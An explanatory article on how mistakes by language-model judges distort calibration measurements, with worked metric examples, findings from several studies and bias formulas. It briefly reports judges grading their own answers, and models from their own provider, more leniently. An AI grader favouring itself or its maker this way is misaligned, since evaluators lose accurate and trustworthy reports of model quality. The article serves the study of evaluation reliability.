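# How errors by language-model judges distort measurements of calibration

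## Measuring calibration on open-ended answers

A language model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. Measuring calibration requires the model's confidence in each answer and a mark of 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it is incorrect.

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing two letters. Free-text answers are harder to mark, so researchers now usually use a second language model, the judge. A calibration metric computed this way compares the model's confidence with the judge's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong.

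### From one question to a calibration score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, and its instructions to the judge contain a worked example. The reference answer, stored with the question as correct, is cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))). The model's answer is cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)). Suppose the model also states a confidence of 80%.

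A program that compares the two expressions character by character finds no match and marks the answer wrong. The judge in the example applies a half-angle identity, reduces the model's expression to the reference answer and marks it correct. The evaluator records a confidence of 0.8 and a mark of 1, then puts the answer in a bin with others of similar confidence. Finally, the evaluator compares the bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that the judge accepted.

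Equivalent formulas are only one reason to use a judge. A model may also write 0.5 where the reference has 1/2, or 500 metres where it has half a kilometre, or give a person's name inside a full sentence. Phan and colleagues warned their human reviewers that exact matching sometimes rejected correct answers. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested six models on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions, and told the judge to accept differences in wording, order and hedging as long as the answer captured the key information without contradicting it. String comparison can't apply this rule. Some graders combine the two methods. OpenJarvis, an open-source project, normalizes the text and tries an exact match first, then calls a judge only if that fails. Exact match is a mechanical check, meaning a program that decides correctness without a language model.

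### The metrics

Confidence, c, is the estimated probability that an answer is correct. A model can state it, as above, or an evaluator can compute it from the model's outputs, for instance by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model gives the same answer. True accuracy, m(c), is the share of answers with confidence c that are actually correct. Perfect calibration means that m(c) = c for every c.

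To see how the usual metrics work, suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence, three of them correct, and five at 50% confidence, two of them correct.

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The two points here, (0.9, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4), lie below it, so the model is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If two bins of equal size have gaps of 0.3 and 0.1, ECE is 0.20. With few answers per bin, ECE tends to be too high even for a calibrated model.

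The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.22.

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, and lower is better. A correct answer at 90% confidence scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, a wrong one at 90% scores 0.81, and any answer at 50% scores 0.25. The mean over the ten answers is 0.29.

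AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. The example has five correct and five incorrect answers, which make 25 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in nine pairs and ties in twelve, so AUROC is (9 + 12/2)/25 = 0.60, compared with 0.5 for chance.

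These metrics measure different things. If the model had stated 50% for all ten answers, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would improve to 0.25, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5 because its confidence would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this kind. OpenAI's o3 had an RMS calibration error of 34% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, far below the 83% of its predecessor o1. Replacing o3's confidences with uniformly random numbers gave an error of 36%. Most of o3's apparent advantage came from spreading its confidences widely on a test where accuracy was low.

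### Two kinds of judge error

A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. The table gives invented counts for 100 answers, of which 40 are correct.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 38 | 2 |
| Answer is wrong | 9 | 51 |

The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks correct, here 9/60, or 0.15. The false rejection rate, b, is the share of correct answers that the judge marks wrong, here 2/40, or 0.05. Statisticians often report the complements instead, which, if "correct" is the positive class, are sensitivity (1 − b, here 0.95) and specificity (1 − a, here 0.85). A judge is lenient if it errs mainly by false acceptance and strict if it errs mainly by false rejection. This judge is lenient, and its verdicts give an accuracy of 47% when the true accuracy is 40%.

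Youden's J combines the two rates as J = 1 − a − b, which is 0.80 in the example. It equals the acceptance rate among correct answers minus the acceptance rate among wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts both kinds of answer equally often, in which case its verdicts carry no information about correctness.

Plain agreement with human graders is a poor substitute for a and b. On a test where only 3% of answers are correct, a judge that rejected every answer would agree with the truth 97% of the time but have a J of 0. Cohen's kappa avoids this problem by adjusting for chance agreement, but it still combines the two kinds of error into one number. Chhikara, for example, reports a kappa of 0.82 for the judge on 100 sampled responses.

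Suppose a judge marks the ten answers from the metrics example and makes one mistake, rejecting one of the three correct answers given with 90% confidence.

| | True marks | Judge's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The model and its confidences are the same in both columns. The opposite mistake can make the model look better calibrated than it is. If the judge had instead accepted one of the wrong answers given at 90% confidence, ECE would have dropped to 0.10.

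Chhikara graded each model's answers twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the model judging itself. The accuracy of LLaMA 3 8B was 4.79% under GPT-4o-mini and 9.27% under its own grading. Its ECE changed much less, from 0.810 to 0.790, because the model's confidence was far above both accuracy figures.

When a calibration error is small, judge errors can account for much of it. Han and colleagues also ran o1 on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems on which current models already scored near the maximum. The model's average stated confidence was 100%, the judge accepted 96.4% of its answers, and the calibration error was 4%. Han and colleagues attributed some of the shortfall in accuracy to errors in the labels and the judging. If those errors explained all of the shortfall, the model's confidence was right and the whole 4% came from the grading.

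### The protocol of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* is the best-known benchmark that reports calibration from judged answers. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 expert contributors. About 24% of its questions are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a short answer.

Phan and colleagues ask each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. They give the question, the full response and the reference answer to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. This judge extracts the final answer, explains whether it matches the reference, and returns "yes" or "no". It also extracts the confidence, so both inputs to the metric come from the judge. The judge may allow a small margin of error on numerical problems, but it must return "no" if there is any ambiguity or inconsistency. Phan and colleagues forbid it to solve the problem itself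 or to argue for a different answer.

That last rule makes the judge's task easier, because comparing two answers takes less knowledge than solving the question. But a "yes" then means only that the answer matches the reference, which may be wrong. In an audit of the public questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the reference answers.

The evaluators turn the verdicts and confidences into an RMS calibration error. Every model did badly at the benchmark's launch in early 2025. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, and o1 had 8.0% and 83%. Low accuracy was partly by design, because the organizers had discarded questions that existing models could answer. With accuracy so close to zero, the calibration error mostly measured how confident the models sounded. GPT-5, released later in 2025, reached an accuracy of 25.3% with a calibration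 error of 50%, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

Those scores are now out of date. In late 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had 54.80% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. The next two models had nearly the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors were 20% and 51%. The judge was still the January 2025 version of o3-mini. Keeping the same judge helps when comparing scores over time, but its error rates may still change as the models and their answers change.

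Scale Labs warns that a different judge or prompt could change the verdict on edge cases, such as how much numerical precision to require, and asks evaluators to document the judge and prompt they use. Its published margins do not seem to account for this variation. The leading score has a margin of ±1.94 percentage points, almost exactly what sampling error alone would give for 2,500 questions, and the calibration errors have no published margins.

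### Abstentions and undecided verdicts

Models sometimes decline to answer, and how evaluators handle these cases can change a calibration score a great deal.

Under the protocol of Phan and colleagues, the judge records "None" when a response contains no final answer, which leads to a verdict of "no", and it enters a confidence of 100 when the response states none. The judge therefore scores a response of "I don't know" with no stated confidence as wrong at 100% confidence. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 90 questions and abstains in this way on ten more. If the ten abstentions fill a bin of their own, ECE rises from zero to 0.10 and the RMS calibration error from zero to 0.32. Both would have stayed at zero if the model had stated a confidence of 0% with each abstention.

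With a third grade, the judge does not have to mark abstentions as wrong. Chhikara had the judge choose between correct, incorrect and not attempted, and it graded between 6% and 33% of responses as not attempted when the models answered without multiple-choice options. The evaluator must still decide whether to count those responses. GPT-4o answered 35.1% of all questions correctly, but 38.1% of those it attempted. For Gemma 2 9B the figures were 5.5% and 8.2%. Chhikara does not specify which responses enter the ECE. A grader can also use the third grade but still count abstentions as wrong in the final score. The grader that Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, publishes for *Humanity's Last Exam* labels an empty response "not attempted" and then scores it as false.

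Leaving abstentions out restricts the measurement to questions the model chose to answer, so models with different abstention rates are scored on different sets of questions. Counting abstentions as wrong rewards guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They found that most popular benchmarks grade this way, and they propose giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and partial credit t for an abstention, with the rule stated in the question. A model then gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.75, for example, it should abstain whenever it is less than 75% sure. This scores the decision to answer more fairly, but it does not provide a confidence for the abstentions, so a calibration metric still needs its own rule for handling them. The safest course is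 to report calibration on attempted answers together with the abstention rate, and to say how any missing confidences were filled in.

An undecided verdict is different because the model has answered, but the judge couldn't decide whether the answer is right. The yes-or-no format of *Humanity's Last Exam* counts ambiguous cases as "no", which makes the judge stricter. Dropping these cases can also distort the score if they are mostly long or unusual answers, which may be right more or less often than the rest. An evaluator can instead compute the score twice, counting every undecided answer first as wrong and then as correct. Three undecided answers out of 100 leave overall accuracy uncertain by three percentage points, but if all three fall in a bin of 20, that bin's accuracy is uncertain by 15 points.

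## How judges mis-grade answers, and how often

A judge's verdict depends on the prompt and on what the underlying model learned in training. Errors arise when the prompt has no reference answer and the model didn't learn the correct answer in training, when the reference contradicts what the model learned, and when the reference is wrong or leaves out acceptable answers. Judges also sometimes give different verdicts when they grade the same answer twice.

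### No reference answer

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They first assessed what each judge knew about the task, then had it grade answers with and without a reference answer in the prompt. Without the reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding it changed up to 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme settings, and these changes generally agreed with a sample of human annotations.

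Judges need a reference answer most on questions they cannot answer themselves. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used 160 questions that financial professionals wrote, with reference answers, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions. Human annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses three times, and the researchers dropped the 14% that had no clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges. Because the annotators had marked these models' answers, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had failed.

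The table gives Cohen's kappa between three of the judges and the human annotators, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
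| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On questions they had answered incorrectly themselves, the judges did little better than chance unless they had a human reference. Kappa also depends on the share of correct responses, which probably differs between easy and hard questions, so the gap between two rows has more than one cause. Within a row the questions are the same, and the human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81.

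The judges in this study also accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference or used one it had written. The same bias may help explain why LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy nearly doubled when Chhikara used it to grade its own answers.

A missing reference does not always make a judge lenient. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 500 pairs from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs a correct answer to each question with a hallucinated one. The judge received the question and answer with the reference answer, with a passage of background knowledge, or with neither. Its balanced accuracy (the average of 1 − a and 1 − b, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses) was 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with the background knowledge and 0.645 with neither.

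With neither, the judge rejected 54% of the correct answers. Hiding the question as well reduced this to 20%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the judge to produce its own answer and use it as a reference. They could not confirm this because the two prompts also differed in wording. Both prompts listed types of defect to look for, which may have encouraged the judge to find some.

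A more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source document. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims, with and without the source documents. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

Giving the judge a reference answer helps if that is the only acceptable answer, but it can make the judge's grades less accurate if many answers are acceptable. On news summaries, a judge that saw the original article had a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a human-written reference summary lowered this to 0.618, because the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged as errors rose from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge flagged sentences that were true to the article but absent from the reference.

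### Judges that override the reference

A judge may be given the reference answer and still not follow it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers in four question-answering datasets with false ones. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, for example, they replaced Shere Khan with the actor Bing Russell. They then wrote one sentence with the original answer and another with the replacement, and asked 13 judges to grade both against the false reference. A judge that follows the reference must accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

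When the reference answer was replaced with a different one, GPT-4o often rejected both the original answer and the answer that matched the replacement. With a random replacement of the same type, it accepted only 26.8% of the matching answers on NQ-Open, a general-knowledge dataset, and 14.0% on SciQ, a set of science questions. With a plausible but false replacement, it accepted 71.2% and 60.5%. Other judges wrongly accepted the original answers. With random replacements on SciQ, Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 77% of the original answers, even though they contradicted the new reference.

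The judge's knowledge from training seems to be the cause. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference answer with the judge's own mistaken answer, so that the two agreed, accuracy hardly fell. Accuracy also fell less on questions about fast-changing facts, where a model's knowledge is probably weaker.

Better instructions only partly helped. Switching to random false references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on NQ-Open by 37.3 percentage points. Telling the model to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 40.3 points, because the reasoning could draw on information from its training. With plausible false references, however, reasoning reduced the loss from 13.0 to 8.1 points.

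Newer models with built-in reasoning do much better. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any dataset. On NQ-Open, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points and the reasoning version lost 7.2. The problem therefore matters most for evaluators who still use older or non-reasoning judges.

The replacement references were false, so a judge that rejected "Bing Russell" broke its instructions but was right about the book. In a real evaluation, overriding the reference causes an error if the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is wrong or out of date, but it can give the correct mark if the reference is wrong. The protocol of *Humanity's Last Exam* rules out overriding the reference, although experts disputed some of its references.

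### Wrong and incomplete references

Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with their MT-Bench questions and found 15 incorrect or inconsistent. They also tested the effect of wrong references by having people edit correct ones so that the final answer changed. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average kappa was 0.69 with the correct human reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong one. A slightly wrong reference can therefore be worse than none. The wrong references mainly caused judges to reject correct answers.

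A judge can also reject a correct answer because the references are incomplete or out of date. In one trivia dataset, the references give Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, as the Australian home of the character Dame Edna Everage. A judge that saw only these references rejected the answer "Melbourne". It also rejected "Columbus" as the largest city in Ohio because the outdated references listed Cleveland.

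While developing their own grader, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had a judge compare 624 answers with reference lists. It wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the lists were incomplete. They also looked at 26 answers that the dataset's labels marked wrong but human annotators found correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

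Judges can also be too strict for reasons other than incomplete lists. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge with human graders on GPT-4o's answers to statute questions that had official answers. The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of answers, and almost all of the disagreements were false rejections. The judge accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the correct ones. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but lacked detail, and the human graders accepted them.

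### A comparison of nine graders on 998 answers

Feng and colleagues then compared their grader, FactForm, with eight existing ones, because grading errors can reverse the choice between methods of producing confidence. They tested the graders on 998 answers they had not used before, one per question, from EVOUNA, a dataset of five systems' answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. EVOUNA labels half of the sampled answers incorrect.

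All nine graders scored all the answers before anyone labelled them. Two annotators then labelled 400 answers, looking up the facts without seeing the references or the scores. These were all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with any of three reference-based judges, and 233 drawn at random from the rest. Feng and colleagues weighted the results so that the 400 represented the full sample. A third annotator settled the two annotators' disagreements. The final labels were 272 correct, 112 incorrect, and 16 that were either abstentions or impossible to determine.

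The graders were of four kinds:

- Three compared text: exact match, token F1, which measured the overlap of words, and containment, which checked whether a reference appeared anywhere in the answer.
- BEM and PEDANTS were small trained models that decide whether two answers are equivalent.
- Three were language-model judges that saw the reference list. One gave a yes-or-no verdict, one chose from five grades, and one gave any score from 0 to 1.
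- FactForm also used a language model, but gave it retrieved evidence and a form to fill in.

All the language-model graders used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Feng and colleagues averaged two runs of each. In the table, lenient error is the average score given to wrong answers, and strict error is the average amount by which scores for correct answers fell short of 1. For a grader that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, these are the false acceptance rate a and the false rejection rate b. Balanced error is the average of lenient and strict error.

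| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% | 41.6% |
| Token F1 | 6.9% | 66.6% | 36.8% |
| Containment | 5.8% | 28.4% | 17.1% |
| BEM | 39.5% | 15.3% | 27.4% |
| PEDANTS | 31.8% | 16.4% | 24.1% |
| Five-grade judge | 7.1% | 16.1% | 11.6% |
| Score judge | 6.2% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| Yes-or-no judge | 2.7% | 19.8% | 11.2% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% | 7.7% |

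Exact match almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected four in five correct answers. The two trained matchers were mainly lenient. All three judges were strict, especially the yes-or-no judge, which accepted 2.7% of wrong answers and rejected 19.8% of correct ones. Its Youden's J was 0.775, compared with 0.17 for exact match.

The sampling probably raised the judges' rate of strict errors. About 30% of the answers that EVOUNA labels incorrect were factually correct, while 4% of those it labels correct were wrong. Since half the sample came from the "incorrect" group, about 22% of all the correct answers had been labeled incorrect by EVOUNA's reference-based method. If most of the systems' answers were correct by those labels, an ordinary random sample would contain fewer such mislabeled answers, and a reference-based judge would look less strict.

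The human labels were also uncertain. The two annotators' kappa was 0.85 on the randomly drawn answers but 0.50 on those where the graders disagreed, and one annotator marked 113 answers wrong and the other marked 88 wrong. FactForm still had the lowest balanced error whichever annotator's labels Feng and colleagues used to settle the disagreements.

### How FactForm works

In FactForm, a language model writes up to three search queries from the question, and a program collects about 4,000 characters of text from Wikipedia. A second call to the model turns the text into a short factual note or reports that the text does not settle the question. Neither call includes the answer under evaluation, so the answer can't influence the evidence. For the 998 questions, 786 notes contained the facts needed and 212 did not.

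The judge then receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with five fields:

1. Does the response commit to one answer, offer several, or give none?
2. Does the answer match a reference? It may be equivalent, more specific, less precise, only part of what the question asks for, or different.
3. If it does not match, does the note support it, contradict it or leave the matter open?
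4. If the answer is different and the note leaves the matter open, is the answer correct according to the model's own knowledge?
5. Does the response contain a false statement about the thing the question asks?

The judge also estimates the probability, h, that a careful human fact-checker would accept the answer. A program then converts the form into a score.

| Result on the form | Score |
|---|---|
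| No answer | 0 |
| Several candidate answers | 0.25 |
| Matches a reference | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the references, note silent | 0.85 |
| Only part of the answer, note silent | 0.60 |
| Different, note silent, model's knowledge: correct | 0.75 |
| Different, note silent, model's knowledge: unsure | 0.50 |
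| Different, note silent, model's knowledge: incorrect | 0 |

A false statement in the fifth field multiplies the score by 0.25. If B is the score after this step, the final score is 0.9B + 0.1h. Suppose an answer differs from every reference and the note doesn't address it, but the model's own knowledge indicates that it is correct. B is then 0.75, and if h is 0.8, the final score is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.755. For "Columbus", the note supported the answer, and the score was 1.00. Categories that judges easily confuse have similar scores, so a small change in verdict usually has a small effect.

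Both the form and the evidence contributed to the result. Without the note, FactForm's balanced error rose from 7.7% to 8.7%. When the model had the same inputs and rules but gave only a probability instead of using the form, the error was 9.2%. Giving the note to the three ordinary judges lowered their errors to between 9.5% and 9.7%.

### Where a plain judge does better

FactForm is better mainly because it accepts correct answers that the references omit. On answers that EVOUNA labels correct, where the references are usually adequate, FactForm's balanced error was 24.4%, compared with 19.2% for the yes-or-no judge. Giving the yes-or-no judge the factual note too cut its error on these answers to 9.2%. FactForm also accepted more wrong answers overall, 7.3% compared with 2.7%, so the yes-or-no judge may be better if the main concern is to avoid overstating accuracy.

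FactForm's advantage also depends on the underlying model. When Feng and colleagues replaced DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm had a balanced error of 7.1% on the 285 labelled answers that every language-model grader scored, compared with about 5% for the plain judges. The difference was within sampling error. These were also easier cases, because Terra had declined to score many of the contested answers with the plain judges' prompts.

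Switching models changed FactForm's scores by 0.033 on average, compared with about 0.02 for the plain five-grade and score judges. Most of FactForm's difference came from 4.4% of the answers, where the two models filled in the form differently and produced very different scores.

Some of FactForm's errors come from the evidence. Asked which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale, one system answered 9 instead of 8. FactForm accepted the answer because the note used as evidence loosely described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9. In another case, asked which team is nicknamed the Black Caps, a system answered "New Zealand Cricket", and FactForm rejected it because the reference named the national cricket team.

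FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer for two runs, about four times as much as a plain judge. Feng and colleagues tested it only on short factual questions in English, with Wikipedia as the source. FactForm also returns a score between 0 and 1, so an evaluator who needs to mark answers correct or incorrect has to choose a cut-off.

### Feedback on buggy programs

Some tasks have too many acceptable answers for a reference list. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied one such task, which was to give students feedback on their code. They asked 14 language models to explain the mistakes in 366 buggy Python programs written by high-school students. Human experts marked the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid, and all 14 models then judged it.

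Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (b below 4%) but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback (a above 75%). Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

Overall agreement hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At that rate, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback agrees with the experts about 91% of the time, yet its Youden's J is 0.21. The judges' estimates of a model's quality also varied widely. The experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

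Jain and colleagues describe the judges as too agreeable. The task may be part of the reason. To reject a piece of feedback, the judge has to work out what the program does, what the student intended and whether the proposed fix would work, and it has no reference to check against if it misses a flaw. About 9.7% of verdicts were also missing at first, mostly because judges did not follow the required output format.

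### Verdicts that change from run to run

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. A temperature setting controls the amount of randomness, and evaluators often set it to 0 to make the results repeatable.

A judge's verdicts can vary even at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, at that setting, compared two models' responses to 50 prompts, repeating each comparison ten times with identical inputs. Its verdict never changed for 80% of the prompts. For the other 20%, about a third of repeated verdicts disagreed. The average rate of changed verdicts across all prompts was 6.4%.

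Other studies found more variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts changed at an average rate of about 14% for two judges on 29 tasks at temperature 1.0. Many tasks had no changes, while a few had verdicts that were split almost evenly. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of outcomes for individual prompts changed on an identical rerun, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points because most changes cancelled out. Changing the judge moved the overall score by up to four points.

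These studies asked which of two responses was better. That can be hard even for a person to decide, so their rates may not apply to a judge that compares an answer with a reference. The comparison of 998 answers is more relevant. The yes-or-no judge's scores were all 0 or 1 and differed by 0.0183 on average between its two runs, so about 1.8% of its verdicts changed. DeepSeek ran at temperature 1 in that test, so a reference and a simple question seem to make verdicts much more stable.

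Judges are less consistent when they rate responses on a scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each, without reference answers and at temperature 0.7. On a given response, the most consistent judges gave their most common rating 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%.

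Unstable verdicts fall unevenly on right and wrong answers. When Feng and colleagues ran four earlier graders twice, the least repeatable verdicts were "cannot judge" and partial credit. Between 79% and 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, so an evaluator who drops such answers removes mostly correct ones and makes the model's accuracy look too low.

Repeating the judgment reduces this kind of error but not the others. For each answer, Feng and colleagues divide the judge's error into a systematic part, its average over many runs, and a random part that differs from run to run. Averaging R independent runs divides the standard deviation of the random part by √R, so four runs halve it, but the systematic part stays the same. If a judge rejects "Melbourne" every time because the references mention only Moonee Ponds, a hundred runs will give the same wrong mark. Several different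 judges do not help either if they all make the same mistake.

Like undecided verdicts, random changes affect the accuracy of a small bin much more than overall accuracy.

### Error rates depend on the set-up

Judges can be very accurate when the answers are simple. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares GPT-5's verdicts with those of a mechanical check on exam questions with whole-number answers. The two agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 responses, and the judge was more lenient on 0.50% and stricter on 0.19%. These are shares of all responses, not the error rates a and b. If only a tenth of the responses were wrong, 0.50% of the total would mean a false acceptance rate of 5%. The comparison also leaves out about a quarter of the responses to these questions, because the check couldn't find a final answer in them.

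The design of a judge affects some verdicts even when every judge has a verified answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) covers 60 judges that differ in the underlying model, the detail of the prompt and the amount of reasoning. All 60 agreed on 429 of 600 answers, so the choice of judge could change the mark on the other 171, more than a quarter of the total. At least 90% of the judges agreed on 124 of those 171, and the remaining 47 were more contested.

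The differences across tasks are far larger. The table gives false acceptance and false rejection rates from the studies above. Some rates are calculated from other published figures.

| Study and task | What the judge had | False acceptance (a) | False rejection (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, trivia, yes-or-no judge | Reference list | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| *Beyond Case Law*, statutes | Official answer | 3% | 15% |
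| Kumar and colleagues, HaluEval | Reference answer | 12% | 4% |
| Kumar and colleagues, HaluEval | Background knowledge | 15% | 15% |
| Kumar and colleagues, HaluEval | Question only | 17% | 54% |
| Jain and colleagues, code feedback, most judges | No reference | Over 75% | Under 4% |
| Jain and colleagues, code feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No reference | 46.5% | 16.2% |

No simple rule predicts whether a judge will be too strict or too lenient. Judges given a reference were strict on trivia and statutes but somewhat lenient on HaluEval. Judges without one were very lenient on code feedback but strict on HaluEval. The direction of the error depends on the model, the prompt, the quality of the references and the kinds of wrong answers in the test.

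An evaluator therefore can't take error rates from one benchmark and apply them to another. Suppose 92.5% of a model's code feedback is valid. A judge with the same error rates as the yes-or-no trivia judge would accept about 74% of it. A judge with a false acceptance rate of 75% and a false rejection rate of 4%, close to what Jain and colleagues found, would accept about 94%.

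## What constant error rates do to calibration error and the Brier score

The effect of judge errors on a calibration metric is easiest to work out when a and b are the same at every confidence level. The judge is then as likely to accept a wrong answer given with 90% confidence as one given with 30%. Real judges don't always meet this assumption, but it gives exact formulas and shows whether each kind of error raises or lowers the metric.

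### Measured accuracy in a bin

Suppose a lenient judge with a = 0.20 and b = 0.02 grades a bin of 100 answers, 65 of them correct. On average, the judge accepts 98% of the 65 correct answers, or 63.7, and 20% of the 35 wrong ones, or 7, so measured accuracy is 70.7% instead of 65%.

In general, a share m of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts 1 − b of those. The remaining 1 − m are wrong, and the judge accepts a of those. So

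measured accuracy = (1 − b)m + a(1 − m) = a + J·m

Subtracting the true accuracy m gives the bias:

bias = a(1 − m) − b·m

The first term comes from false acceptances and the second from false rejections. They cancel when m = a/(a + b). The judge overstates the model's accuracy below that point and understates it above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, whose bias changes sign at an accuracy of 0.75. The sign changes at 0.20/0.22, or 0.91, for the lenient judge above, and at 0.09 for a strict judge with the two rates swapped. A clearly lenient judge therefore overstates accuracy in almost every bin, and a clearly strict one understates it.

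A similar change of sign appears in real data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using a judge model's own answers instead of the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct when it had chosen the same option. Two models that were both wrong chose the same option about 60% of the time. Each judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had answered wrongly. These results match the formula only loosely, since a and b changed from one graded model to the next. Some judges graded models from their own provider especially leniently.

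The formula is also a straight line with slope J, so judge errors shrink the differences between bins. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two judges grading two small models on mathematics and biology questions, and found values from 0.09 to 0.67. If two bins have true accuracies of 0.25 and 0.65, the measured difference between them is 0.27 when J is 0.67, but less than 0.04 when J is 0.09. In the second case the reliability diagram is almost flat, however informative the model's confidence is. When the two error rates add up to 1, J is 0 and measured accuracy equals a in every bin. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, prove that a noisy outcome is independent of the true one exactly under this condition.

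### Four bins under a lenient and a strict judge

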